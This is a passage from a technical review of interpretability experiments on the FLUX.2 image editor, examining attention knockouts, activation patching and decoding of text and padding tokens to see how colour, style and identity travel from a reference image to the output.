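The judge answered a different question for each cut. When reference→text was closed, it had to say whether the picture had lost the property, and when reference→output was closed, whether the property was still there. Ge and colleagues converted both answers into the share of edits in which the property disappeared.

This matters because of a rule in the judge's instructions. If it could not answer from the images, it had to give a score of 0 with the reason "cannot determine", and 0 is also the score for "no":

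| Blocked flow | Question | An undecided case counts as | Effect on the reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference→text | Has the picture lost the property? | Kept | Too low |
| reference→output | Does the picture still have the property? | Lost | Too high |

This is an inference from the published prompts. The paper prints the questions for reference→text and describes those for reference→output as the same with the polarity reversed. It doesn't report how many cases the judge left undecided.

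For colour and style, blocking reference→text caused the greater loss. The rule understates that loss, so undecided cases could only make the reported difference between the cuts too small. They could inflate the identity result, because there blocking reference→output caused the greater loss, and the rule overstates it.

Even a few such cases would matter. If the judge was undecided on 5 of the 90 people under each cut, and the score was wrong every time, the corrected losses would be 51.1% for reference→text and 71.1% for reference→output. The gap would shrink from 31 percentage points to 20. With 14 such cases under each cut, both losses would be 61.1% and the gap would disappear. That many seems unlikely, but a few are plausible, since a person in a new scene may be small or facing away.

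A judge that tends to answer "no" in borderline cases could have the same effect without ever answering "cannot determine". The prompt describes the judge as "strict", which may have encouraged this tendency.

The wording of the style question could produce an error in the other direction. When reference→text was blocked, the judge counted the style as lost if the picture looked more realistic than the normal edit, even if it was still half a cartoon. If the reversed question asked whether the cartoon style was still present, the same picture could count as having kept it. This might inflate the difference between the two cuts for style, though hardly by 81 percentage points.

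The printed questions also include the name of the blocked flow, and the judge is told in the colour question that a yes means the colour depended on that flow. It would be better to ask the same neutral question about every picture, without mentioning the flow, and to count undecided cases separately.

### What a loss implies about the route

Ge and colleagues base their conclusion on a rule given on the study's project page. When only one of the two knockouts destroys a property, they infer that the property normally travels to the output by the route which that knockout closed.

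A useful way to check this rule comes from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They distinguish components that are necessary for a behaviour from those that are sufficient for it, and compare the possible arrangements to logic gates. With an AND gate, both components have to work. With an OR gate, either is enough. Applied to the two routes, this gives four patterns:

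| Blocking the text route | Blocking the direct route | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Property lost | Property kept | The text route is necessary, and it is sufficient when the direct route is closed |
| Property kept | Property lost | The direct route is necessary, and it is sufficient when the text route is closed |
| Property kept | Property kept | Either route is sufficient (OR) |
| Property lost | Property lost | Both routes are necessary (AND), or the cuts did general damage |

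The rule works fairly well for colour edits, most of which follow the pattern in the top row. It works less well for identity edits, where at least 20 of the 90 follow the pattern in the bottom row.

Even in the top row, "necessary" does not specify what the text tokens contribute. They may carry the yellow itself, or they may need to attend to the reference to resolve "this color" before directing the output tokens to copy the yellow from the reference. In the second case, blocking reference→text would remove the colour even though the text tokens never carried it.

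The other cut counts against this alternative. With reference→output attention cut in every block, the output tokens could not copy anything directly from the reference, but the colour survived in 277 of 320 edits, so the text tokens must have carried it in those cases. The intact model may still normally copy the colour directly, under the direction of the text, and use the text tokens as carriers only when it can't. Ruling that out requires changing the text tokens while leaving the direct route open, as Ge and colleagues did by copying text activations from one edit into another.

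Blocking reference→text also leaves the detour reference→output→text→output open. This strengthens the result for colour and style, because the large losses occurred even with the detour available. However, a face that survives the block is weaker evidence that identity bypasses the text tokens, since some of the information may still have passed through them. It seems unlikely that much facial detail would travel this way, but the knockout doesn't exclude it.

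### Removing the reference partway through the network

In a further experiment, Ge and colleagues closed the detour. They disabled reference→output attention in every block up to a chosen cutoff block, but still let the reference tokens pass content to the text. After the cutoff, they disabled all attention into and out of the reference tokens, which removed them from the rest of the computation.

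In this experiment, the output tokens never attend to the reference, so its content can reach them only through the text tokens, which must receive it before the cutoff. If the chair still comes out green, the text tokens must have encoded the color by then and passed it to the output tokens.

Ge and colleagues tried each of the 32 blocks as the cutoff for two edits, a chair in the green of the reference and a cartoon boy eating ice cream. With an early cutoff, neither the green nor the cartoon style appeared. The cartoon style appeared in full once the cutoff came after the 8th double-stream block, and the green once it came after the 10th single-stream block (the 18th block overall). They call these points the binding layers, meaning the depth by which the text tokens have taken up the property. Decoding the text tokens identified the same two blocks.

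The binding layer for style is also the last double-stream block, after which text and image tokens share weights. After this layer, 24 blocks remain in which the text tokens can pass the style to the output, compared with 14 after the binding layer for colour. It is a little odd that a plain colour binds later than a drawing style, and Ge and colleagues do not explain why.

If the cutoff comes before the first block, the model generates a picture from the text alone. A cutoff after the last block is identical to the ordinary knockout of reference→output, which preserved the colour in 86.6% of edits and the style in 83.6%. An earlier cutoff should not preserve more, since the text has fewer blocks in which to take up the content.

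We don't know how much less it preserves, because Ge and colleagues present the cutoff results as example images and report no rates. Besides the two sweeps, they show a few edits with the cutoff fixed at the binding layer, including a dog, a blue hat and a pink vase. These examples show that the text route can be enough by itself, but not how often it is or whether the binding layers are the same for other colours and styles.

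The text tokens reset at each of the four denoising steps, so they have to take up the green again each time. Even so, Ge and colleagues suggest that an editor could save computation by skipping most attention to the reference after the binding layer. This would suit edits that need only a colour or a style, but an edit that has to preserve a face would lose the direct flow that the face mostly depends on.

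### Backup routes and counterweights

The size of a loss does not reliably measure how much a route contributes to an ordinary edit, because the rest of the network can respond to the cut. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B increased the effect of another attention layer, which partly compensated for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70% of the original effect. The knocked-out layer therefore looked much less important than it was, though removing it still had some effect.

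Removing a component can also disrupt later components that depend on it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) separates this damage from repair by subtraction. If a component directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. If the score fell by 0.8 instead, the extra 0.3 would come from damage to later components.

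In FLUX.2, repair would make a blocked route look less important than it is, and damage would make it look more important. Ge and colleagues suspect that the model has backup routes, because neither their knockouts nor their copying experiments worked every time. The colour survived in 44 of the 320 edits with reference→text blocked, and in those edits the colour information may have taken the direct route.

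More recent work casts doubt on the idea that a backup switches on only when something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of the signal in these neurons, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the 81 components they tested, the contribution followed a straight line:

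contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it depends on the signal. Fifty-two of the components had a negative γ, meaning they worked against the signal even in the undisturbed model. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. The other 16 reinforced the signal.

Suppose that a main component adds 3 to the score, a counterweight subtracts 1, and everything else adds 5, for a total of 7. If the main component is removed, the counterweight has nothing to oppose and stops subtracting, so the total becomes 5. The score falls by 2 rather than 3 because the subtraction has stopped, although it looks as if a backup component had added 1.

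If FLUX.2 contains counterweights of this sort, the small colour loss from blocking reference→output could conceal a larger direct contribution in the normal edit. Nobody has shown that it does, and results from true/false verdicts may not carry over to the colour of a chair. Still, reducing attention to the reference gradually would reveal more than cutting it completely, because it would show whether the colour fades in proportion or persists and then drops suddenly.

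### Activations the model would not normally produce

Any intervention can also put a network into a state that never arises in ordinary use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the circle's edge, gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle at a distance of r√2 from the origin. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in three common intervention methods, but not in attention knockout.

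A departure may be harmless if the directions in which the activations have moved don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. The intervention might then produce the result the researcher expected, but through a mechanism the model never normally uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that such cases are hard to catch because, in a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

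FLUX.2 is in a better position than most networks in this respect because its developers trained it to generate images from text alone as well as to edit them. It is therefore normal for the model that neither output tokens nor text tokens attend to a reference. But its training would not have included cases where one group could attend to the reference and the other could not.

General damage to the picture is a poor explanation for the results as a whole. It should have harmed every property, but blocking reference→text was much worse for colour and style, and blocking reference→output was worse for identity. A control that blocks randomly chosen tokens with the same attention mass as the reference would make this argument stronger. Wu and Summa made a similar comparison between attention sinks and random tokens, but the FLUX.2 study's tables include no such control.

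When reference→text attention was blocked, 49 of the 90 people remained recognisable and the bathroom did not change, so the output tokens were still drawing on the reference. This counts against another explanation for the missing colour, which is that the block makes the text tokens look as they do in ordinary text-to-image generation, and the output tokens might then ignore the reference. In that case the colour would be lost even if it never travelled through the text.

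## Copying text-token activations: what they contain and what they transfer

In attention knockout, the experimenter blocks attention between chosen tokens and checks what the edit loses. In activation patching, the experimenter instead copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks whether the second run gains a property as a result. Patching can settle whether the text tokens carry the yellow of the chair themselves or only direct the output tokens to copy it from the reference, a question the knockouts left open.

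### Source run, target run, site and metric

A patching experiment needs two runs that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs a language model on the Louvre prompt (the source run) and saves the activations at one site, meaning a particular layer and token, such as the output of one MLP at the last word. They then run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the target run) and replace the activations at the same site with the saved ones. They could measure the effect using the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If the patch raises this difference, the copied activations contain information about the landmark, because the two prompts are otherwise the same.

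A positive result means that the copied activations are enough to transfer the property, given everything else in the target run. It shows little about how the information got into those activations. For example, activations copied after the 18th block depend on all of the first 18 blocks of the source run, so the patch alone doesn't show which of those blocks mattered.

Null results are harder to interpret. The site may lack the property, or it may hold the property but need a second component that the experimenter did not copy, as in an AND gate. The target run may also have its own version of the property that overrides the copied one. Or the property may transfer in part, but too weakly for the metric to register. Yes/no metrics can easily miss partial transfer, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous ones for exploratory work. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in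 Language Models* (2023) also reports that the choice of metric and method can change the apparent result of a patching experiment.

### Decoding text tokens into a picture

The text-to-image lens of Ge and colleagues is a patching experiment with a nearly empty target run. One of their examples starts from a photograph of an auditorium and the instruction "Add a podium". The procedure has five steps:

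1. Run the edit as usual.
2. Save the activations of the text tokens after the 8th double-stream block, in the first denoising step.
3. Start a second generation with no reference and an empty prompt, which still produces a full set of padding tokens.
4. Replace those tokens with the saved ones before the first block, and repeat this at each of the four denoising steps.
5. Let the generation finish and look at the picture.

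The result was an auditorium with a podium on the stage. When Ge and colleagues gave the model the same instruction and noise but no reference image, it generated a podium against a blank background.

The saved text tokens must have contained the auditorium, because the second generation had no other source for it. The output tokens start the first denoising step as pure noise, so the auditorium came from the reference tokens, either directly or through the output tokens within those first eight blocks.

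The idea comes from Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, who studied the text encoders of two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd. An encoder normally passes only its last layer to the image generator. Toker and colleagues took the hidden states hˡ of an earlier layer l, applied the encoder's final normalisation LN, and let the generator draw from the result:

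image = Diff(LN(hˡ))

In DeepFloyd's encoder, which has 24 layers after the input, a plain object such as a cow became recognisable somewhere between layers 4 and 16, and a coloured object between layers 16 and 20. Two objects with different colours were decoded correctly only around layers 20 to 24. This method decodes a prompt before it reaches the image generator, whereas the lens for FLUX.2 decodes text tokens inside the generator, after they have attended to a picture.

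It is surprising that this works, because the saved activations come from a quarter of the way through the network, yet the second generation takes them as fresh input and runs them through the first eight blocks again. Ge and colleagues conclude that whatever the text tokens absorb stays in the same form as ordinary text input, which would also explain why it seems to include only what words can describe. But the lens could miss anything the tokens hold in another form, because the second generation might not draw it.

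The pictures also depend on which block the activations come from. Ge and colleagues ran the lens after different blocks for several edits. By the 8th double-stream block, it showed a church behind a lamp post, a traffic cone in a parking garage and a capybara drawn as an illustration. After later blocks, the church lost its shape, the garage disappeared and the capybara turned realistic again. The information may have left the text tokens or changed into a form that the first block cannot use.

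### How often reference content appeared

The judge, again Claude Opus 4.7, compared each lens picture with the reference and with a picture the model generated from the same instruction without a reference.

| Edits | Property the judge looked for | Share showing it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour transfer | The colour of the reference | 100.0% (98.8–100.0) |
| Style transfer | A more cartoonish, less photographic look | 91.8% (88.9–94.0) |
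| Object addition | Any visible trace of the reference | 76.8% (73.7–79.6) |
| Object removal | Any visible trace of the reference | 69.0% (65.5–72.3) |
| Human customisation | The identity of the person | 0.0% (0.0–4.1) |

The rate for colour is not directly comparable with the others because Ge and colleagues used a different procedure to measure it. The standard lens produced only a slight tinge, and they found it hard to say whether a given picture was yellow because of the reference. They instead saved the text tokens after the 18th block, inserted them at the same block of the second generation and used a single denoising step. This produced poor pictures in which the colour was unmistakable.

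The 100% result is good evidence that the text tokens contain the colour by the 18th block. It doesn't show that they contain colour more reliably than style, because Ge and colleagues chose the colour procedure for how clearly it brought out the colour and didn't use it for the other properties. The faint tinge shows that the standard lens can barely detect a property even when the text tokens contain it.

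The question for scenes was very lenient. The judge had to answer yes if it could point to anything that came from the reference and was missing from the comparison picture, including a colour, a texture or a shape, so a wall of roughly the right brown would have been enough. The examples are much better than that, and the auditorium, a cockpit and a sports field are all easy to recognise. But the 76.8% and 69.0% don't measure how often the lens recovered the kind of place. A useful control would be to show the judge the lens picture from a different edit and count how often it still found a trace of the reference.

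The style question has a similar weakness. A clip-art look anywhere in the picture counted, and activations in an unfamiliar position might make a picture look less photographic regardless of what they contain. Running the lens on the edits with photographic references would show how often this happens, but the published rate appears to cover only the 450 edits with drawn references.

The judge was asked whether the person in the lens picture was a different individual from the one in the reference, and an undecided case would have counted as the same person. The 0.0% rate for identity therefore means that the judge answered "different" every time. The interval is consistent with 90 edits, the same number as in the knockout.

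### Copying text tokens from one edit to another

The lens shows what information the text tokens contain, but an ordinary edit might not use that information. To test whether it does, Ge and colleagues copied text tokens between two edits with the same instruction and different references. The two runs started from different noise, so a shared seed can't explain a resemblance.

In one pair that Ge and colleagues show, the instruction is "draw a car in this color". The source reference is a green square and the target reference a yellow one. The experiment runs as follows:

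| Stage | What happens in the target run |
|---|---|
| Blocks 1–18 | The text tokens can take up yellow from the square, and the output tokens can take it up from the text or directly from the square |
| After block 18 | Text tokens from the source run, which hold green, replace the target's own |
| Blocks 19–32 | The output tokens attend to the green text tokens and also to the yellow square, which can write yellow back into the text |
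| Next denoising step | The text tokens reset, and the same sequence starts again from the updated output |

The car came out green even though the output tokens could attend to the yellow square in every block, so the green information in the text tokens overrode any yellow information the output tokens got directly from the square.

The green car also shows that the text tokens specified the colour itself, rather than only pointing the output tokens to the reference image. The reference in the run that received the copied tokens was yellow, so tokens that only pointed to it would have produced a yellow car.

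The colour tests combined 56 ordered pairs of eight colours with 8 instructions, for a total of 448 tests. The source colour appeared in 412 of them (92.0%). For style, Ge and colleagues copied text tokens from an edit of a drawing into an edit of a photograph of a similar subject, using 18 subjects, 5 instructions and 5 pairs of seeds. The result became more cartoonish in 87.6% of the 450 tests, even though the target reference was a photograph and the instruction asked for a photograph.

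General damage probably doesn't explain these results. In one example, a photographed boy became a cartoon but kept the stripes on his shirt and the shape of the fence behind him. The judge also very rarely reported a transfer when Ge and colleagues copied only the tokens that spell out the instruction, so it was not answering yes to every disturbed picture.

The judge's verdicts don't show how complete the transfers were. For colour, the judge had to say only whether the result was closer to the source colour than to the target colour. Solid colours would allow a continuous measure. Let c be the average colour of the car, c_S the source colour and c_T the target colour, each as a vector of red, green and blue values. The position of the car between the two colours is then

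s = (c − c_T)·(c_S − c_T) / |c_S − c_T|²

where 0 means the target colour and 1 the source colour. With pure yellow at (255, 255, 0) and pure green at (0, 255, 0), a yellowish-green car at (75, 255, 0) has s = 180/255, or about 0.71. It would probably count as a full success, although the yellow square had clearly influenced it. An average of s over the 448 pairs would show how much the direct route still contributes when the two routes disagree.

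In an ordinary edit, the text tokens and the direct route from the reference image favour the same colour for the car. Suppose the text tokens influence the colour with a strength of 2 and the direct route with a strength of 1. When the experimenter makes the two conflict, the output follows the text tokens, but in an ordinary edit a third of the influence comes directly from the reference. A high transfer rate can therefore occur even if some colour information takes the direct route, as long as the text tokens have the stronger influence.

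The patch also doesn't show how the green reached the text tokens in the source run. From the second denoising step on, the source's output was probably already greenish, so the text tokens could have picked up some green from the output. But in the knockouts, colour usually disappeared when the text tokens could not attend to the reference, which suggests that most of it enters them by reference→text. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence for both halves of the text route for solid colours.

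How far this finding extends is less certain. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patching result applies only to the kind of inputs tested. Here the colour references were eight plain squares containing only colour, and each instruction told the model to use "this color". A photograph of a red car between two blue houses would be a harder test, because the text tokens would have to hold the right colour for the right object. The style test covers only cartoons and photographs, and only in one direction, since Ge and colleagues did not copy photographic text tokens into an edit of a drawing.

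The patching experiment did not include scenes, so the claim that text tokens carry scene setting to the output rests on the lens and on individual examples. Copying text tokens from an edit of a church into an edit of a parking garage would be an easy way to test this claim.

### Why a stranger's face does not cross

To test identity, Ge and colleagues used every ordered pair of 10 people with 5 shared instructions, for a total of 450 tests. The judge saw photographs of both people and rated the result as looking more like the source person, A, than the target person, B, in 3 tests (0.7%).

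This null result alone is weak evidence about what the text tokens contain, because the output tokens could attend to B's photograph, with all its facial detail, throughout the target run. The result shows that A's text tokens do not override the photograph, but they might still contain some information about A's face.

The test also does not show that B stayed recognisable after patching, although Ge and colleagues write that patching has no effect on identity. The patch inserts information about A and removes information about B at the same time. If it had given B a different age or hair colour, B might have become unrecognisable without looking like A, and the test would still have counted this as a failed transfer. This matters because 41 of 90 edits lost the person's identity when the text tokens could not attend to the reference. It would help to also ask the judge whether the result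 still looks like B.

Unlike the edit-to-edit experiment, the lens uses no reference in its second generation, so A's face had no other face to override. It still never appeared. However, the lens moves the text tokens to a position they did not come from, so it may fail to draw what they contain. The edit-to-edit experiment avoids this problem by putting the tokens back into the same block. Together, the two null results make it unlikely that the text tokens contain a usable copy of a stranger's face after the 8th double-stream block.

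The text tokens may still pick up more of the person's identity in later blocks. In the reference→output knockout, the output tokens could never attend to the photograph, yet the person remained recognisable in 21 of the 90 edits. Whatever made the person recognisable in those edits must have come through the text tokens, which could attend to the reference in all 32 blocks. This is hard to reconcile with a lens result of 0 in 90 unless the later blocks add detail, the lens loses detail, or the judge accepted some of these pictures because of hair, build and clothes. The lens worked for colour at a later block and without moving the tokens, but Ge and colleagues do not report testing faces that way.

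Copying the text-token activations did transfer general traits. When the reference showed an Asian man, the lens produced an image of an Asian man, but with different hair and clothes. Such traits probably transfer because they take very little information to specify. The model can already draw an Asian man, a cartoon or a parking garage, so the text tokens only have to indicate which one to draw. The model has not learned a stranger's face, so the text tokens would have to encode the face itself.

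Famous people fit this explanation. Toker and colleagues decoded prompts that named 30 celebrities and found that facial features became recognisable in the last layers of the encoder. Text representations can therefore determine a particular face that has a name. None of the published FLUX.2 experiments used celebrities as references, so it is untested whether the lens would recover one from a photograph.

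### Text tokens that absorb the unfinished picture

Two studies of FLUX.1-dev, which has no reference tokens, also found picture content in the text tokens. In this model, that content can only come from the output tokens, through the output→text path.

Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book". Some of the pictures left out one of the objects. They trained linear probes on the key vectors of each object's word to predict whether the object would appear. In the early layers, the probes did little better than chance. In the middle layers, the probe on the best attention head reached 91.0%, and those on at least 300 of the 1,368 heads exceeded 80%. The word is the same in every layer, so the improvement must come from something the text tokens picked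 up as they passed through the model.

Baek and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this signal. They took the average difference between the keys of missing and present objects and added it to the words' keys during generation, shifting them toward those of missing objects. The score for drawing all the objects rose from 0.81 to 0.92 on prompts with two objects and from 0.18 to 0.40 on prompts with six. In this case, the text tokens both recorded the state of the picture and affected what the model drew next.

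Dahary, Koren and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-fly Repulsion in the Contextual Space for Rich Diversity in Diffusion Transformers*, came closer to edit-to-edit patching. They generated two pictures from the same prompt with different noise, then repeated the first generation while blending its text-token activations with those of the second:

h = h₁ + α(h₂ − h₁)

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the second run's activations completely replace the first's, as in the FLUX.2 experiment. As α rose, the picture changed gradually and stayed sharp. With the prompt "a person with their pet", the dog became more like a cat, and the woman's facial features became more like those in the other picture. Blending the image latents in the same way produced ghostly overlays, because the two pictures had different layouts.

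This supports the finding that text tokens carry style and general appearance. The shift in facial features only slightly complicates the result for identity. The model had generated both women, so it could already generate their faces, and moving towards a face is a weaker result than reproducing it. Dahary and colleagues also show this experiment for only two prompts and report no rates.

Their main method makes images generated at the same time more varied by pushing their text tokens apart. In one example, they applied it to FLUX.1 Kontext with a reference image and the instruction "a person running a marathon". The edits became more varied while the content of the reference stayed intact. We would expect this if fine detail passes directly from the reference image to the output, but a single example can't establish that it does.

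### Questioning activations in natural language

The lens decodes activations into a picture, which a judge must interpret. A newer approach trains a language model to answer questions about the activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) developed such decoders for language models, and *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) extended them to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

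Yamamoto and colleagues use a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as their decoder. A small convolutional network compresses the activations of the image tokens into 64 vectors and inserts them into the decoder's hidden states, in place of 64 placeholder tokens. They trained the system on about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generations. The questions cover both details stated in the prompt and details the image model added, such as the colour of a letter A when the prompt specified only "capital letter a".

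At the 6th of 28 denoising steps, the decoder answered questions about the finished picture much more accurately than a vision-language model given the picture decoded at that step. The decoder did poorly without activations or with activations from a different picture, so it was not relying on the question alone. It could already read layout, lighting and viewpoint by then. Accuracy on colours, textures, clothing and hair rose more in later steps.

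Yamamoto and colleagues also used gradients through the decoder to look for the parts of the model behind a given answer. They scored 1,375 components for attributes such as the colour of a door, then used activation patching to swap the outputs of the highest-scoring ones between two generations. Swapping the top 4 changed the attribute in 56.2% of cases and swapping the top 32 changed it in 86.3%, compared with 7.5% and 12.5% for random components. The share of the effect that attention heads contributed through text tokens fell in later denoising steps.

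For an image editor, a decoder of this kind would have to read the text tokens. Its advantage over the lens would be that an experimenter could ask "What kind of place is this?" and check the answer, which is a stricter test than looking for any trace of the reference. The decoder would be less suitable for identity, because a sentence can't specify a stranger's face. Even a perfect decoder could report only traits like age and hair colour.

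A decoder can also answer correctly by guessing from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how decoders for language models can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. In an editor, the text tokens contain the instruction, so a decoder that recovered "Add a podium" might guess that the reference shows an auditorium even if the activation contained no information about the image. Comparing answers across different references with the same instruction would expose such guesses.

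Wrong answers are ambiguous in the same way as a blank lens picture. Yamamoto and colleagues note that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that their decoder failed to extract it. They trained the decoder on a single image model and used a language model to judge its answers, without checking those judgments against human ones.

In *Draw and Tell*, Khan, Chen and Song (2026) went further and trained the image model itself to describe its picture. They added description tokens to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and to FLUX.2 klein 4B, a smaller relative of the editor that Ge and colleagues studied. These tokens attend to the prompt and the picture, and a single language-model layer turns them into words. The text and image tokens can't attend to them, so the description doesn't directly affect the picture. But the training added hundreds of millions of parameters for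 generating text and also adjusted the original network. The descriptions therefore show what a diffusion transformer can be trained to describe about its picture, which may be more than its text tokens held before the training.

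## Which text tokens hold the reference content

Copying text tokens from one edit to another can turn a yellow car green. Only a few of those tokens come from the instruction "draw a car in this color", and most of the rest are padding tokens, which have no meaning of their own. Ge and colleagues repeated their experiments on the instruction tokens and the padding tokens separately and found the reference's colour and style mainly in the padding.

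### Why a text sequence contains tokens without content

Image generators process prompts in batches. This is simplest when all the text sequences are the same length, so short prompts are extended with copies of a padding token. Language models normally mask padding so that other tokens can't attend to it. Toker, Galil and colleagues point out in *Padding Tone* (2025) that text-to-image models often leave it unmasked, so the network can use it like any other token.

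Many recent models use a chat model as the text encoder, so their software wraps the prompt in the format of a chat message. This adds template tokens, including markers for where the message starts and ends and who is speaking. Qwen-Image drops the template tokens before the prompt and keeps the five after it: an end-of-message marker, a line break, a start-of-message marker, the word "assistant" and another line break. FLUX.2 [dev] keeps all 33 of its template tokens, most of which belong to a fixed message about how to describe images.

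A network may use such tokens as registers, which store information that belongs to no particular word or image patch. A padding token is suited to this because, unlike the token for "car", it has no meaning to preserve for later blocks. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Sudakov et al., 2026) suggests a further reason, based on registers added to image generators. Every image patch counts towards the training loss, so its final activations have to predict the picture. Registers don't count towards the loss, so the network can store anything in them. The same is true of text tokens in FLUX.2, because the model discards them after the last block.

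### Earlier results from text-to-image models

Toker, Galil and colleagues tested six text-to-image models by replacing either the prompt's tokens or its padding with "clean" padding, taken from a prompt containing only padding. They first made this replacement at the text encoder's output. The padding there held almost no information about the prompt in Stable Diffusion and FLUX, whose developers had kept the encoder frozen while training the image generator, but it held a lot of information about the prompt in two models with a trained encoder.

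They then made the replacement inside FLUX.1-schnell, before every attention block and at every denoising step. When only the padding came from a normal run, the pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the originals. The figure was 0.46 with clean padding throughout and 0.91 when only the prompt's tokens came from the normal run. The encoder had put almost nothing in the padding, so this content must have entered the padding inside the diffusion transformer. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a picture that looked cosy but otherwise matched the prompt poorly. Ge and colleagues later found something similar for the style of a reference image.

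In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) generated images from one prompt token at a time, taken from the encoder's output, mostly with FLUX.1-schnell. For 89% of the words and expressions they tested, at least one token was enough to produce the thing described. For example, the encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican. In words and expressions with more than one token, 52% of the tokens could not produce the thing by themselves. Tokens contained something from elsewhere in the prompt in only 11% of the pairs of items they compared.

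Content tokens therefore also seem to have spare capacity, at least when they leave the encoder, so it was not obvious in advance that an editor would store reference content in the padding instead.

### Padding and content tokens in FLUX.2

The table shows the share of tests in which copying a group of tokens transferred a property, and the share in which a property disappeared when that group could not attend to the reference.

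| Test | Padding only | Content only | All text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying transfers colour | 85.0% | 0.4% | 92.0% |
| Copying transfers style | 82.0% | 2.9% | 87.6% |
| Copying transfers identity | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Blocking removes colour | 70.0% | 5.0% | 86.2% |
| Blocking removes style | 62.9% | 27.6% | 97.3% |
| Blocking removes identity | 16.7% | 7.8% | 45.6% |

Copying only the padding tokens worked almost as well as copying all the text tokens, though a hint of realism remained in some style examples. Copying only the content tokens had almost no effect.

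Ge and colleagues also applied the text-to-image lens to each group. The padding alone reproduced the kind of place shown in the reference but sometimes left out the object that the instruction asked for, such as a camera or a hot air balloon. The content tokens alone produced that object but nothing from the reference. When the instruction was to remove something, they produced an empty picture. The paper gives examples of these results but no rates.

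The content tokens could still hold some colour despite the 0.4% result for colour. When Ge and colleagues copied only the content tokens, the target run kept its own padding, which held the target's colour. Any source colour in the content tokens may have been too weak to override it. The lens is better evidence that the content tokens hold little colour, because its second generation has no reference to supply a competing colour.

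The two groups also differ greatly in size. If klein 9B uses 512 text tokens, as FLUX.1-dev does, "draw a car in this color" takes up about six of them, and padding tokens outnumber content tokens by more than 80 to 1. A fairer comparison would copy six tokens from each group. If six padding tokens were enough to make the car green, the model would clearly be storing the color preferentially in padding. Padding's advantage might come only from having more tokens if those six worked no better than the content tokens.

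### Why the knockouts are less clear-cut

Blocking reference→padding removed the colour in 70.0% of edits, compared with 86.2% when reference→all text tokens was blocked. Ge and colleagues suspect that the information takes another path through the content tokens, or that a backup mechanism takes over.

Information can easily take such a detour in this architecture. With the reference→padding path cut, a content token can still pick up the color yellow from the reference in one block and pass it to the padding in the next. The padding can also pick it up from the output. The knockout cuts only one route into the padding, whereas copying replaces everything the padding has accumulated by that point, by any route.

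The counts fit this explanation. Colour disappeared in 224 of 320 edits when the padding could not attend to the reference, in 16 when the content tokens could not, and in 276 when neither could. The first two sets cover at most 240 edits. In at least 36 edits, therefore, the colour disappeared only when both groups were blocked, so either group alone was enough to preserve it. The same calculation gives at least 31 of 450 edits for style.

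For identity, it gives at least 19 of 90 edits, nearly half of the 41 in which blocking all text tokens made the person unrecognisable. Either group can often supply what the text contributes to recognising a person. The judge answered the same question in all these knockouts, so the problem of opposite questions doesn't affect the comparison.

The style results are harder to explain. Copying the content tokens transferred style in only 2.9% of tests, yet style disappeared in 27.6% of edits when those tokens could not attend to the reference. The content tokens may affect style without storing it. The style instructions ask for "a photograph", and that word may have more influence when the content tokens can't attend to the reference. These instructions are also longer than the colour ones, so the knockout affects more tokens. Neither explanation has been tested.

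### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

Li, Li and colleagues found that Qwen-Image makes similar use of nominally empty tokens when it generates pictures from text alone. They use "identity" to mean the kind of object, such as an apple or a banana, which counts as a global property in this report.

The five template tokens receive 76% of the attention from image tokens to text when prompts are short, but they contain little information about the prompt when they leave the encoder. Li, Li and colleagues replaced these tokens in 40 prompts with their averages over 100 other prompts. Most pictures hardly changed, with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals. A few changed drastically, usually into a portrait of a person, which the model also generates from an empty prompt.

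To find where the model encodes the object, one experiment ran a distilled version for a single denoising step, once with "An apple" and once with "A banana". It then copied the queries, keys and values of more and more attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. When the heads that attended most to the prompt were copied first, the apple did not become a banana and the picture drifted towards the default portrait. When the heads that attended least to the prompt were copied first, about 18% of the 1,440 heads were enough to produce a banana. At least in this test, then, the heads that attend most to the prompt are not the ones that determine the object.

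This doesn't point to the template tokens specifically, because the copied heads also included the image tokens' queries, keys and values. In a more direct test, Li, Li and colleagues masked the template tokens' attention. The apple stayed largely intact when the template tokens couldn't attend to the prompt, but disappeared within the first two blocks when they couldn't attend to the image tokens. Masking the first block alone had little effect, presumably because the image tokens were still pure noise then.

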